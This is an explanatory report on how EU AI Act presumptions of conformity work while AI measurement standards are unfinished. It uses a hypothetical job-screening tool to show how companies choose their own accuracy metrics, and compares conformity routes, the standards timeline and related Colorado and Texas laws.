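# Presumptions of conformity and company-chosen AI tests before measurement standards exist

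## What a presumption of conformity is and what a measurement standard supplies

A presumption of conformity is a rule of European Union product law. Once the EU has listed a technical standard in its Official Journal, a manufacturer that builds a product to that standard need not prove separately that the product meets the legal requirements the standard covers. An authority that thinks the product is unlawful has to prove it. The rule applies to lifts, machinery, toys, medical devices and many other goods, and since 2024 it has also been part of the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. It has been of little use for AI so far because most of the standards for measuring an AI system's accuracy, robustness or dangerous capabilities are unfinished. Companies therefore choose their own tests, and authorities have to rely on the results.

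### Broad requirements, detailed standards

Since a 1985 reform called the New Approach, EU product legislation has set only "essential requirements" and left the technical detail to standards. The European Commission described this division in its reply to a European Ombudsman inquiry, opened in September 2025, into how AI standards are made. According to the Blue Guide, the Commission's handbook on product rules (Official Journal of the European Union, 2022), an essential requirement defines a result to attain or a hazard to deal with but does not prescribe a technical solution. For example, a law can require that a lift must not fall but leave the type of brake unspecified.

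Under this method, authorities judge a product against the technical know-how of the day it goes on sale, so engineers keep their freedom of design and legislators need not amend the law each time technology changes. The law is somewhat vague as a result. According to the Blue Guide, legislators therefore aim for wording that authorities can enforce and can use to assess a product even where no standard exists. The AI Act's clause on accuracy makes that aim harder to meet.

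*Regulation (EU) No 1025/2012* (2012), which governs European standardisation, defines a standard as a voluntary technical specification that a recognised standards body has adopted for repeated use. A harmonised standard is one that a European standards organisation has adopted at the European Commission's request in support of an EU law. The three European standards organisations are CEN, CENELEC (for electrical engineering) and ETSI (for telecommunications).

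### From request to presumption

The process starts with a standardisation request, in which the Commission sets out what the document must contain and by when. The Commission first consults the standards organisations and stakeholder groups, and the organisation that receives the request has one month to accept or refuse it. For AI, the Commission sent CEN and CENELEC a first request in 2023 and replaced it in 2025. The Commission's *General FAQ* on AI standards lists ten subjects, including risk management, data quality, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity.

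A joint committee of the two organisations, CEN-CENELEC JTC 21, writes the drafts. Its experts come through the national standards bodies, and Commission officials attend only as observers. In a standard, "shall" marks a requirement, "should" a recommendation and "may" a permission (Bisconti and Galisai, 2026, *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union*). A document that contains only recommendations cannot support a presumption, according to *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, a 2024 brief from the Commission's Joint Research Centre. Each harmonised standard has an annex, usually with a Z in its label, that matches the standard's clauses to provisions of the law.

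The national bodies then comment on the draft and vote on it. Since a 2022 amendment, only their representatives may decide to accept a request or to adopt, revise or withdraw a standard. Companies can send experts to help with the drafting but have no vote of their own at this stage. After adoption, each national body publishes the text as a national standard and withdraws any national standards that conflict with it. The document is now a harmonised standard, but it still gives its users no legal advantage.

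Before a standard can give a presumption of conformity, the Commission has to approve it. Commission staff check the text against the standardisation request and the law, and for the AI standards they plan to use a checklist agreed between the Commission and CEN-CENELEC. Under that checklist, a standard should leave no room for arbitrary choices, and its tests should be reproducible and able to show compliance objectively. Its requirements should concern the design and properties of the product, not the competence or resources of the company behind it. The Commission can accept the standard, accept it with restrictions, or refuse it, but it cannot rewrite the technical content.

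If the European Commission accepts a harmonised standard, it publishes the standard's reference in the Official Journal. This step, called citation, sets the date from which the presumption of conformity applies. It also changes the standard's legal status, because the EU's Court of Justice held in *Public.Resource.Org* (2024) that harmonised standards with such legal effects form part of EU law and that the public interest in reading them justifies their disclosure.

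Under Article 40 of the AI Act (reproduced at artificialintelligenceact.eu), an AI system that conforms to all or part of a cited standard is presumed to meet the Act's requirements "to the extent that those standards cover those requirements or obligations". If a cited standard covers accuracy but not cybersecurity, following it gives the provider, the company that develops the system and puts it on the market, the presumption for accuracy only. The provider must prove cybersecurity some other way, and it remains responsible for working out which risks its product poses. It gains no presumption by naming the standard in its paperwork without applying it. KAN, the German commission that represents occupational safety in standards work, cautions in *Presumption of conformity* that even a cited standard may not cover every aspect that matters.

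Within those limits, the presumption "shifts the regulatory burden of proof" from the provider to the authorities, according to the Commission's FAQ. Bisconti and Galisai write that without a cited standard, every provider has to invent its own proof of adequacy, and every assessor has to judge evidence that is hard to compare across cases. When standards are missing or inadequate, Article 41 of the Act allows the Commission to write its own technical rules, called common specifications, which carry the same presumption.

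A member state or the European Parliament can object that a cited standard does not entirely satisfy the requirements it is meant to cover, and must give detailed reasons. The Commission then consults a committee or sector experts and decides whether to keep, restrict or withdraw the citation. Companies and consumer groups cannot start this procedure. A standard that loses its citation can remain in voluntary use, but following it no longer shifts the burden of proof.

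### What Article 15 asks of a hiring tool

Suppose a software company sells employers a program that screens job applications. The program reads CVs and application forms, scores each applicant, and either passes them on to a recruiter or rejects them. The company might train a model for this one job or build on a general-purpose model, which can perform a wide range of distinct tasks and which other firms can also build into their products. Companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, are called frontier developers.

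The AI Act classifies software that filters job applications as high-risk, a category for systems that could seriously harm people's health, safety or fundamental rights. According to the timetable on artificialintelligenceact.eu, the Act's accuracy requirements will apply to makers of this software from 2 December 2027. The Digital Omnibus on AI, a law of July 2026, postponed the original date.

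Those requirements are in Article 15 of the Act (European Commission online edition). High-risk systems must achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" and perform consistently in those respects throughout their life. Recital 74, in the Act's preamble, ties "appropriate" to the system's intended purpose and the generally acknowledged state of the art, but neither gives a number. *European AI Standards* (Kilian, Jäck and Ebel, 2025) describes the high-risk requirements as deliberately abstract because standards were meant to make them concrete. The provider must declare the system's accuracy levels and the metrics behind them in the instructions for use. The maker of the hiring tool must therefore state a figure, but Article 15 doesn't specify what it should measure.

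The article requires the Commission to "encourage, as appropriate, the development of benchmarks and measurement methodologies" together with metrology and benchmarking authorities. (Metrology is the science of measurement; a benchmark is a fixed set of test tasks with a rule for scoring them.) This duty is mild and has no deadline. A resulting benchmark would not give anyone a presumption of conformity unless it was included in a cited standard or a common specification.

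The same recital refers to EU law on weighing and measuring instruments. An inspector who checks a shop scale has a unit of mass, a set of reference weights and a maximum permissible error for each load. No comparable reference exists for judging whether a job applicant is good. Vocabulary is a related problem. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) finds that the Act's legal terms do not match the terms used in machine-learning research, and that whoever writes the standards, guidelines or benchmarks will have to connect them.

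### What a measurement standard contains

A measurement standard is an agreed specification of what to measure, how to measure it and how much to trust the result. Some standards also set the value that a product must reach. The right-hand column below shows an example for the hiring tool, with invented values.

| Element | What it fixes | Possible entry for the hiring tool |
|---|---|---|
| Property | The quality under test, in words that two laboratories would read alike | Agreement with a panel of three trained recruiters who read each application in full |
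| Metric | The formula that turns results into a number | Recall: the share of qualified applicants whom the tool passes |
| Test data | Which cases, how many, and from where | 1,000 applications for several occupations, none of which the developer has seen |
| Procedure | The steps and conditions of the test | One fixed software version, with five runs on every application |
| Uncertainty | How far the number could be off, and how to calculate that | A 95% confidence interval, plus the spread between runs |
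| Threshold | The value the product must reach, if the standard sets one | Recall of at least 75%, with the whole interval above that line |

Each row changes the outcome. Suppose the panel finds 100 of the 1,000 applicants qualified, and the tool passes 150 people, including 80 of those 100. Its recall is 80%. Its precision, the share of people it passes who are qualified, is 80 out of 150, or 53%. Its plain accuracy, the share of all decisions that match the panel's, is 91%, because it also rejects 830 of the 900 unqualified applicants. A program that rejected everybody would have 90% plain accuracy and zero recall. The maker could truthfully print any of the tool's three figures in the instructions for use.

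Uncertainty matters just as much. The recall figure rests on only 100 qualified people, so its standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 100), or 4 percentage points, and the 95% interval runs from roughly 72% to 88%. That interval includes the 75% threshold, so the test does not establish whether the tool meets it. With 1,000 qualified applicants and the same recall, the interval would shrink to about 77.5% to 82.5% and the tool would pass. When no standard fixes these choices, the maker does. The result is a company-chosen test, in which the firm whose product is being tested sets the metric, dataset, procedure or threshold.

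Unlike a scale, an AI model can give different outputs for the same input, so a second laboratory cannot expect to reproduce the first one's results exactly. Bisconti and Galisai propose to define reproducibility as stability of the measured property under controlled variation. Laboratories would take a baseline with settings fixed, vary the conditions in ways that resemble real use, and report how much the metric changes across runs and hardware. This seems workable for a metric such as recall, but it is harder for properties such as bias or the potential for manipulation, which depend on context and which, according to Bisconti and Galisai, a single score does not capture.

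Published documents already cover parts of the table. The aai-institute's *Accuracy, Robustness and Cybersecurity*, a guide to Article 15, refers to ISO/IEC TS 4213:2022, an international document that gives a broad overview of statistical metrics for classification, the kind of sorting the hiring tool does. The overview can help the maker compute recall correctly, but the maker still chooses whether to report recall or plain accuracy.

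### Standards for processes

A process standard governs how an organisation works. For the hiring tool, it might require the company to keep a list of known risks, put a named person in charge of testing, write down its reasons for choosing a metric and review complaints every quarter. The company could do all of this conscientiously and still sell a tool that rejects most of the qualified applicants.

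The best-known example in AI is ISO/IEC 42001:2023, an international standard for AI management systems. The Commission decided that it could not serve for the AI Act's requirement that providers run a quality management system, because the standard and the Act define "risk" differently and give the management system different purposes. The JRC makes the same complaint about international AI standards more generally, because they tend to protect the objectives of the organisation that uses AI, whereas the Act addresses risks to individuals. Neither objection rules out process standards, which have their place because the Act requires some processes.

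The line between the two kinds blurs for accuracy. The JRC doubts that standards can prescribe metrics and thresholds for every high-risk system. It wants the harmonised standards mainly to supply general requirements that make a provider's chosen metrics and thresholds "demonstrably appropriate". Bisconti and Galisai argue that general standards should describe methods and that documents for each sector should add the thresholds, because a miss rate that is tolerable in content moderation would be unacceptable in medical diagnosis. Their argument is persuasive for thresholds, which are partly a matter of policy. Metrology cannot determine how many qualified people an employer may wrongly turn away. The argument is much less persuasive for uncertainty and test procedure, which need not vary much between a hospital and a personnel department.

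If the accuracy standard takes the form the JRC expects, companies will still choose their own tests after its citation. The maker of the hiring tool would gain the presumption by selecting and justifying its metric in the prescribed way, and an authority that preferred a different metric would then have to prove that the tool does not meet Article 15.

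## What the law accepts as proof while standards are missing

The maker of the hiring tool can get a presumption of conformity with Article 15 only from a harmonised standard cited by the Commission (Article 40) or a common specification (Article 41). Until one of these covers accuracy, the maker has no presumption, however carefully it chooses and defends its metric.

The Commission has endorsed a voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI models. A company that signs it may rely on it to show compliance, but signing does not give the company a presumption of conformity. Recital 41 of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Digital Omnibus on AI, says such codes have limited legal effect and "do not grant a presumption of conformity". A recital only explains a law, but the articles are consistent with it. Article 53(4) lets providers rely on a code but uses the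 word "presumption" only for harmonised standards.

A company without a presumption of conformity can still sell its product, but Article 16 requires providers to demonstrate conformity when a national authority makes a reasoned request. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up text from the law firm Osborne Clarke, shows that the Act defines conformity assessment only as the process of demonstrating whether a high-risk system fulfils the requirements. The Act does not define what makes a demonstration good enough. It is much more specific about who examines the proof and when, and those rules differ for a hiring tool, a face-recognition system, a toy and a general-purpose model.

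One AI standard, EN 18286, now has its citation in the Official Journal. It sets out a quality management system for organisations that provide AI systems, according to CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026). It became applicable on 14 October 2026, after the Commission published its decision there, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Harmonised standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. Because it is a process standard, it does not help the maker of the hiring tool prove that 80% recall is enough.

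Its exact legal effect is also slightly odd. Article 40(1), in the version on artificialintelligenceact.eu, gives high-risk systems a presumption of conformity with the requirements in Chapter III, Section 2 of the Act (Articles 8 to 15). The duty to run a quality management system is in Article 17, in Section 3. The Digital Omnibus added a sentence to Article 40(2) that mentions a presumption for both sections, so the legislators evidently think the presumption covers Section 3 too, but they left paragraph 1 unchanged.

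### The hiring tool under internal control

Annex III to the Act lists eight areas of high-risk use, and employment is the fourth. According to the European Commission's *Article 43* page, the provider follows internal control in every area except biometrics and no notified body takes part, so nobody outside the company examines the tool before sale. An accuracy standard would not change this, though a citation would give the company a better position in a later dispute.

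The provider's work on its metric begins during development, when Article 9(8) requires it to test the system against metrics and probabilistic thresholds that it has defined beforehand and that suit the system's intended purpose. The provider therefore cannot run the test, see 80% recall, 53% precision and 91% plain accuracy, and then decide which of the three it was aiming for. But it can decide in advance to aim for 90% plain accuracy, which a program that rejects everybody would also reach.

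The choice then goes into the technical documentation, whose minimum contents are listed on the European Commission's *Annex IV* page. Point 2(g) requires the testing procedures, the main characteristics of the test data, the metrics, and test reports dated and signed by the responsible people. The dates let an authority check later whether the company set its threshold first. Point 4 requires an explanation of why the metrics are appropriate for this system. Under point 7, the provider lists the cited standards it has applied. If it has applied none, it describes in detail the solutions it adopted instead, including any other standards or specifications. The maker of the hiring tool could name ISO/IEC TS 4213, the overview of classification metrics, and explain how it calculated recall.

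Point 3 of Annex IV is the most demanding entry for this product. The file must state the tool's accuracy for the specific groups of people on whom the company intends it to be used, as well as its overall accuracy. Suppose the test includes 100 qualified applicants, 60 men and 40 women, and the tool passes 50 of the men and 30 of the women. Recall is then 83% for men and 75% for women. With only 40 qualified women, the 95% interval for their figure runs from about 62% to 88%, so the test cannot show whether the tool is biased. Annex IV does not require an interval, so the file is equally complete on this point whether the company enters these figures or better-founded ones from a larger test.

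Since the Digital Omnibus, small and medium-sized companies and the next size up ("small mid-caps") can supply the Annex IV elements on a simplified form that the Commission is to draw up.

Once the technical documentation exists, the company assesses itself under the four-point procedure in *Annex VI*. It verifies that its quality management system meets Article 17, and it examines the documentation to assess whether the AI system meets the requirements. It also verifies that the design process and the plan for monitoring the tool after sale are consistent with the documentation. So the engineers who chose recall, or their colleagues, decide whether recall was a good choice. The procedure does not require a second test, a different dataset or anyone from outside the team.

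The provider then signs an EU declaration of conformity, affixes the CE mark and registers the tool in an EU database. No official approves the metric in any of these steps.

AESIA (2025), Spain's AI supervision agency, offers the most concrete official advice to companies in its non-binding guide to accuracy, which it wrote for the period before harmonised standards arrive. One of the guide's two running examples is a system for deciding employee promotions, similar to the hiring tool. AESIA asks the provider to select suitable metrics, set their values according to the system's intended purpose, check the reasons for the selection, and keep accuracy consistent for as long as the system is in use. The guide also covers statistical significance and includes a self-assessment questionnaire. This is good practice, and a company that follows it will have a much better file than one that does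 not. But the agency leaves both the metric and its minimum value to the provider, as Article 15 does.

### Who can question the metric after sale

The employer that buys the tool gets the accuracy figure and the metric in the instructions for use. Under Annex VIII the provider also uploads those instructions to the EU database, most of which is public, so a rejected applicant or a researcher should be able to find out that the provider declared plain accuracy but not recall. Neither can read the technical file, where the provider explains why the metric is appropriate.

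The market surveillance authority, the public body that checks products already on sale, can inspect that file. Under Article 74 it can obtain the documentation and the training and test datasets, and it can request the source code if its other tests and audits have not settled the matter. The authority is normally national. But according to recital 31 of the European Union's Omnibus, the Commission's AI Office has exclusive competence, with some exceptions, where the same company or corporate group made both the system and its underlying general-purpose model. The AI Office would therefore oversee a hiring tool that a frontier developer builds on its own model, but a national authority would oversee the same tool if a small software firm built it on another company's model.

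Anyone with grounds to think that a provider has infringed the Act can complain to the authority under Article 85. Bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality commissions, can also ask the authority for documents under Article 77 and, if the documents are not enough to determine whether the tool discriminates, ask it to organise a technical test.

Suppose such a complaint arrives and the authority thinks the company should have used recall. Because no presumption applies, the company has to show that plain accuracy is an appropriate measure for a tool that screens job applicants. This would be hard, because a program that rejects everybody can also have high accuracy. The authority would have a harder case if the company had chosen recall with a threshold of 65%. It would need some reason to say that 75% was the lowest "appropriate" level, and neither the Act nor any cited document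 contains one. It would have to argue from the state of the art, and the company would dispute that argument.

If the authority concludes that the tool breaks the rules and presents a risk, it can order a correction and then restrict or withdraw the product under Article 79. Fines for a provider can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. These powers all depend on someone reviewing the file, so in practice the company's metric stands from the first day of sale until an authority has the staff and a reason to examine it.

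Article 43(4) requires a new conformity assessment after a "substantial modification", a change that the original assessment did not foresee and that affects compliance or alters the system's purpose. The provider carries out this assessment too. For a tool that keeps learning from new applications, changes the provider planned and documented in advance do not count as substantial.

Without new legislation, the Commission can use Article 43(6) to require notified bodies to assess some or all of the other Annex III systems. It must first consider how well internal control has worked and whether enough notified bodies exist. Evidence that self-assessment works poorly for hiring software could therefore lead the Commission to require outside assessment, but someone would have to collect that evidence.

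### Biometric systems and the notified body

For biometric systems, by contrast, a missing standard can rule out self-assessment. Annex III point 1 covers emotion recognition and the use of faces or other bodily features to identify people remotely or sort them into sensitive categories. Under Article 43(1), the provider may assess such a system itself only if it has applied harmonised standards or common specifications. It must use a notified body if neither exists, if it has applied only part of a standard, or if it has not applied an available common specification. If the Commission has cited a standard with a restriction, the provider must also use a notified body for the restricted part.

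So for now every biometric provider needs an outside assessor. EN 18286 does not change this, because Article 43(1) refers to standards for the requirements in Section 2, which do not include the quality management duty. The provider can pick any notified body, except where police, immigration or asylum authorities or EU institutions will use the system. In those cases a market surveillance authority takes the notified body's place.

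The European Commission's *Annex VII* page describes a two-part assessment in which the notified body examines the provider's quality management system and then its technical documentation. The second part is the first independent review of the tests the company chose. Under point 4 of the annex, the notified body can access the training and test data and demand further evidence or further tests. If it is dissatisfied with the provider's tests, it must carry out adequate ones itself. As a last resort, it can ask for access to the trained model. A successful provider receives a certificate that lasts at most four years for Annex III systems.

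No standard fixes the metric or the pass mark for the notified body either, so two assessors could reasonably reach different conclusions about the same face-matching error rate. The provider also chooses and pays its assessor, which gives it a reason to prefer a lenient one. Still, someone who did not build the system reads the test report before anyone buys the product and can repeat the test, a check that the maker of the hiring tool does not face.

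It is not obvious why the legislators drew the line here. Biometric identification can lead to a wrongful arrest, but a hiring tool can shut a person out of work at hundreds of firms without anyone noticing. The Act's explanation, in recital 125, is partly practical: third-party certifiers have limited experience in this field, so the scope of outside assessment should be narrow in the initial phase.

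### AI inside regulated products

A third group of systems is built into products that already have EU safety rules, such as medical devices, lifts and toys. The provider follows the assessment procedure that the product's own law requires, and that assessment also covers the AI Act's requirements. The Omnibus replaced Article 43(3), which sets this rule. The old wording, still on the European Commission's page, applied only the parts of Annex VII on technical documentation. The new wording adds the parts on the quality management system, a change that recital 18 presents as a technical correction.

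Many product laws, including EU toy law, let a manufacturer skip the notified body if it has applied harmonised standards covering all the relevant requirements. Under the amended Article 43(3), the maker of a ride-on toy with an AI component that brakes before it hits an obstacle can keep this right to self-assessment only if it has also applied harmonised standards or common specifications covering all the requirements in Section 2 of the AI Act. It would need cited standards for accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity, data quality, human oversight and the other requirements. Without them, it has to use the notified body.

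The same paragraph also reassures manufacturers that they need not choose an outside assessment solely because their product contains a high-risk AI system, which seems to conflict with the condition. Recital 20 repeats this and adds that they may continue to rely on harmonised standards. The reassurance and the condition are compatible once the standards exist. If some standards are still missing when these rules begin to apply in August 2028, a manufacturer might cite the reassurance and an authority might cite the condition. The condition ought to prevail because it is more specific.

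The Omnibus also addresses the shortage of assessors. Notified bodies that already work under a product law may also assess the AI requirements, provided that the authorities checked certain competences when approving them. These bodies must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028. A body experienced in testing pressure vessels or hearing aids may therefore have to judge whether a manufacturer chose a suitable accuracy metric.

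The Omnibus also moved machinery to the part of Annex I where most of the AI Act does not apply directly, and the Commission must write equivalent AI requirements into the Machinery Regulation. Under the new Article 2(13), the Commission must also specify by August 2027 which AI Act requirements can be dropped because a product law already protects people at least as well. In those cases a company would prove compliance using the product law's tests.

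### General-purpose models and the code of practice

The Act has separate rules for the large models that other firms build on. The Commission supervises these models, and they need no conformity assessment before release. Article 53 requires all their providers to supply documentation and meet some other duties. Providers of the most capable ones, which the Act calls models with systemic risk, have further duties under Article 55, including evaluating their models with standardised protocols and tools that reflect the state of the art. For most dangerous capabilities, nobody has standardised such protocols.

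The code of practice fills the gap. Under Articles 53(4) and 55(2), a provider may rely on a code to demonstrate compliance until a harmonised standard is available. A provider that neither follows a code nor complies with such a standard must demonstrate other adequate means, which the Commission assesses. (Recital 41 of the Omnibus refers to Article 54(2) instead of 55(2). This looks like a slip, since Article 54 concerns the representatives that foreign providers appoint in the EU.)

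Before a code can serve this purpose, the Commission must assess it under the amended Article 56(6). The Commission must decide whether the code covers the obligations in Articles 53 and 55, taking "utmost account" of the opinion of the AI Board, a committee of member-state representatives, and publish the result. The original version also allowed the Commission to approve a code by a formal legal act and give it general validity across the EU. The Omnibus removed that power on the ground that a code with such limited effect did not need such approval.

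The difference between relying on a code and having a presumption of conformity is clearest in a contested case. A provider with a presumption can wait for the Commission to prove a breach, whereas a signatory has shown only that it follows an adequate code and may still have to explain why its particular tests satisfy the Act. The gap is narrower in everyday supervision. In its 2025 guidelines on general-purpose models, the Commission says that for companies that follow an adequate code, it will focus on checking their adherence to it, which makes supervision predictable. Article 101 also requires the Commission to take commitments under a code into account when it sets a fine, so a signatory's fine may be smaller.

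If the Commission doubts a provider's tests, it can run its own under Article 92, which applies when the provider's information is insufficient or when the Commission is investigating a systemic risk. It can appoint independent experts to do this. A panel of scientists can alert the Commission to a risk, and companies that have built products on the model can complain. The hiring-tool maker could complain if its supplier withheld information it needed. Members of the public have no comparable formal procedure against the model itself.

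### Common specifications

The Commission could end much of this uncertainty by writing the technical rules itself, but Article 41 allows this only under two conditions. First, it must have asked European standards organisations for a harmonised standard, and they must have refused, missed the deadline, or produced standards that do too little to protect fundamental rights or do not comply with the request. Second, the Official Journal must contain no reference to a standard covering the requirements, and the Commission must not expect one within a reasonable period.

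The second condition is harder to apply because CEN-CENELEC can miss repeated deadlines and still have a draft that seems about a year from completion, and the Act does not say whether a year is reasonable. The citation of EN 18286 should not prevent the adoption of common specifications for high-risk systems, again because the standard concerns Section 3 and those specifications concern Section 2.

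For general-purpose models, the obstacle comes earlier in the process. According to the European Commission's FAQ, the standards now in preparation "focus specifically on high-risk AI systems". Unless the Commission first requests a standard for general-purpose models, it cannot adopt a common specification for them, and the code remains the only official document a provider can rely on.

If the conditions for a common specification are met, the Commission consults an advisory forum, and a committee of member-state representatives votes on the draft. A common specification puts more pressure than a cited standard on companies that use their own solutions, because a provider that departs from it must justify that its solution is at least equivalent. When the Commission later cites a harmonised standard on the same subject, it has to repeal the specification, so common specifications are meant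 to be temporary.

The Commission has not yet used its power to adopt common specifications. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU Commission not considering mandatory requirements despite AI standards delays*, reported that officials told EU lawmakers in October 2025 that there was not enough time or staff to develop them. Recital 40 of the Omnibus still counted them among the delayed instruments in July 2026, and the Commission appears to have adopted none since. Its reluctance is understandable, because to write a common specification on accuracy it would have to answer, with fewer engineers, the questions that have held up the standards committee.

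The Commission has chosen a softer option and is drafting contingency guidelines in case the standards are late, according to *Commission prepares fallback guidelines amid delays to technical standards*, a report by CADE, a civil-society project on digital policy. Such guidelines can show a company what the Commission expects and make a national authority less likely to object, but they give no presumption of conformity, since Articles 40 and 41 do not mention them.

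### Shortcuts for data and cybersecurity

Article 42 contains two narrow exceptions that need no AI standard. Under paragraph 1, a system trained and tested on data reflecting the setting of its intended use is presumed to meet one of the data requirements, in Article 10(4). The hiring tool would qualify if its developers trained and tested it on applications from the countries and occupations where employers will use it, but this presumption does not cover accuracy. Under paragraph 2, a system certified under an EU cybersecurity scheme is presumed to meet the cybersecurity requirements of Article 15, as far as the certificate covers them.

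Under paragraph 3, which the Omnibus added, a high-risk system that falls under the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's security law for software and connected devices, is "deemed" to comply with the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements if it meets the conditions in Article 12 of the Cyber Resilience Act. The product and the manufacturer's procedures must fulfil that law's essential requirements, and the manufacturer's declaration under it must demonstrate the level of protection required by Article 15 of the AI Act. Lawyers usually read "presumed" as open to rebuttal and "deemed" as final, so an authority that disagrees would have to dispute that the conditions are met.

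The rule already existed in the Cyber Resilience Act, and according to recital 19, the legislators repeated it in the AI Act to make it more visible. It spares companies from proving the same thing twice, and it lets a manufacturer's own declaration under one law serve as proof under another. Article 15 lists threats specific to machine learning, such as poisoned training data and inputs that trick a model into mistakes, so a declaration that dealt only with passwords and software updates should not satisfy the condition. The hiring tool is probably a product under the Cyber Resilience Act if employers install it, but generally not if it runs entirely on the company's website.

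Accuracy has no such shortcut, because no other EU law supplies a test for whether software judges job applicants well.

### Framework credits in Colorado and Texas

Two American states give legal credit for following a framework that contains no metrics, an approach the EU rejected. They credit the AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US federal agency, published in 2023. It organises the work under four headings (govern, map, measure, manage). Under "measure", an organisation selects suitable metrics and documents them, but the framework prescribes no formula, dataset or pass mark.

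Colorado's Senate Bill 24-205, as enacted in 2024, requires developers and users of high-risk AI to take reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination. If the attorney general sues, the court presumes that a company took reasonable care if it complied with the duties the law lists, though the attorney general can try to rebut this. An employer that uses a hiring tool must, among other duties, run a risk management programme and complete regular impact assessments. The state judges whether the programme is reasonable by reference to NIST's framework, ISO/IEC 42001 or a comparable framework. The impact assessment must state "any metrics" the company used to evaluate performance. An employer could therefore report plain accuracy as its metric, comply with the other duties, and still be presumed to have taken reasonable care.

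The legislature postponed the law in 2025, and the text has been under revision since. The 2024 wording shows how a state can write such a credit, but it is not a reliable guide to a company's duties in Colorado at the end of 2026.

ISO/IEC 42001 is the same management standard that the Commission declined to accept for the AI Act. The two positions differ partly because the laws have different requirements. The Colorado act requires a company to behave carefully, and evidence about its management is relevant to that, whereas Article 15 of the AI Act requires a product to perform well enough.

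The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, which took effect on 1 January 2026, requires less. Its main rule for private hiring tools forbids developing or deploying AI with the intent to discriminate unlawfully against a protected class. A worse result for one group does not by itself prove intent. If a tool finds 83% of the qualified men and 60% of the qualified women, and nobody checked for a difference, that gap alone would not establish a violation.

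Texas also provides a safe harbour that protects a defendant from liability if it discovers its own violation in one of several ways, such as through outside feedback or adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the system misbehave. An internal review also counts if the company substantially complies with NIST's profile for generative AI or another recognised framework. Following a framework is not enough by itself, although summaries tend to describe the safe harbour as protection for anyone who follows NIST. Separately, the act creates a rebuttable presumption that a person used reasonable care. This presumption does not depend on any framework.

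In both states only the attorney general can enforce these laws, so a rejected applicant cannot sue under them. The Texas attorney general can demand information about a system after a complaint, including the metrics the company uses to evaluate it. The state can therefore see the company-chosen test, much as authorities in Europe can through the technical file, but Texas law does not require the metric to be appropriate.

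### The routes side by side

| Route | Legal effect | Who picks the test | Who can contest it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal control (hiring tool and most other Annex III uses) | The provider may sell, but must prove conformity on request | The provider | The market surveillance authority or AI Office, after sale; anyone can complain to the authority |
| Biometric system without a fully applied standard | The provider needs a certificate before sale | The provider, though the notified body can run its own tests | The notified body before sale, the authority afterwards |
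| AI in a regulated product | The product law's procedure applies; self-assessment requires standards for all the AI requirements | The manufacturer, subject to any notified body | The notified body, where one takes part, and the authority |
| Code of practice for general-purpose models | A way to demonstrate compliance, with no presumption | The model provider, within the terms of the code | The Commission, including by its own evaluation |
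| Common specification (none so far) | Presumption for the requirements it covers | The Commission, as far as the specification goes into detail | An authority can rebut the presumption; a member state can seek an amendment |
| Cyber Resilience Act declaration | The system counts as meeting the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements | The manufacturer, under that act | Authorities, by showing that the conditions are not met |
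| Colorado, 2024 text | Rebuttable presumption of reasonable care | The company | The attorney general |
| Texas | No liability for certain violations the company finds itself; rebuttable presumption of reasonable care | The company | The attorney general |

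## The record of the European standards work

The European Commission has twice asked CEN and CENELEC for AI standards, and their joint committee, JTC 21, missed the deadline both times. By early December 2026 the Commission had cited one standard, on quality management. The draft on accuracy, which matters most to the maker of the hiring tool, was just reaching public comment.

### From the first request to the postponement

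CEN and CENELEC created JTC 21 in June 2021, the year the Commission proposed the AI Act. The Commission sent the committee its first request in May 2023, with a deadline of April 2025, while Parliament and the member states were still negotiating the law. The final text appeared on 12 July 2024, nearly fourteen months after the request, so the experts spent more than half of their allotted time writing technical detail for wording that could still change.

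In September 2024 CEN and CENELEC reported significant delays, according to the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025). About a dozen officials then reviewed every draft in February 2025, two months before a deadline. The faults they found were basic. The Commission later told the European Ombudsman that there were problems with the level of detail in the technical requirements, the structure and scope of the standards, and how the standards fitted together.

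The June 2025 decision, C(2025) 3871, replaced the first request. It kept the same ten subjects, adapted them to the final law and set a new deadline of 31 August 2025, ten weeks away. CEN and CENELEC had two months to submit an updated work plan, so the plan and the finished standards were due at almost the same time. It seems unlikely that anyone expected the standards by then. In September 2025 the JTC 21 secretariat gave a Council working party a different deadline, August 2026, in slides circulated as the Council of the EU's *Standards in support of AI Act* (2025). The decision does not contain that date. The confusion may have arisen because the high-risk rules were then due to apply in August 2026.

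| Date | Event | Months after the first deadline |
|---|---|---|
| 22 May 2023 | The Commission adopts its first request | |
| 12 July 2024 | The final AI Act appears in the Official Journal | |
| April 2025 | First deadline | 0 |
| 23 June 2025 | The Commission adopts its second request | 2 |
| 31 August 2025 | Second deadline | 4 |
| 14–16 October 2025 | CEN and CENELEC shorten their procedure and aim for the end of 2026 | 5½ |
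| 30 October 2025 | The quality management draft goes out for comment | 6 |
| 12 July 2026 | CEN and CENELEC adopt EN 18286 | 14 |
| 14 October 2026 | The Commission cites EN 18286 | 17½ |
| 28 February 2027 | The second request expires | 22 |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules start for hiring tools and other Annex III systems | 31 |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules start for AI in regulated products | 39 |

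JTC 21 delivered no harmonised standard by either 2025 date. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, lists the missing standards as one reason for the Digital Omnibus. The EU had already postponed cybersecurity rules for radio equipment on similar grounds. According to the JRC, the high-risk rules were originally due to start in August 2026, with an extra year for AI in regulated products. The Omnibus delayed the first date by 16 months and the second by 12. EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) reported the Council's final approval on 29 June 2026, although the Parliament's timeline dates the adoption to 29 May.

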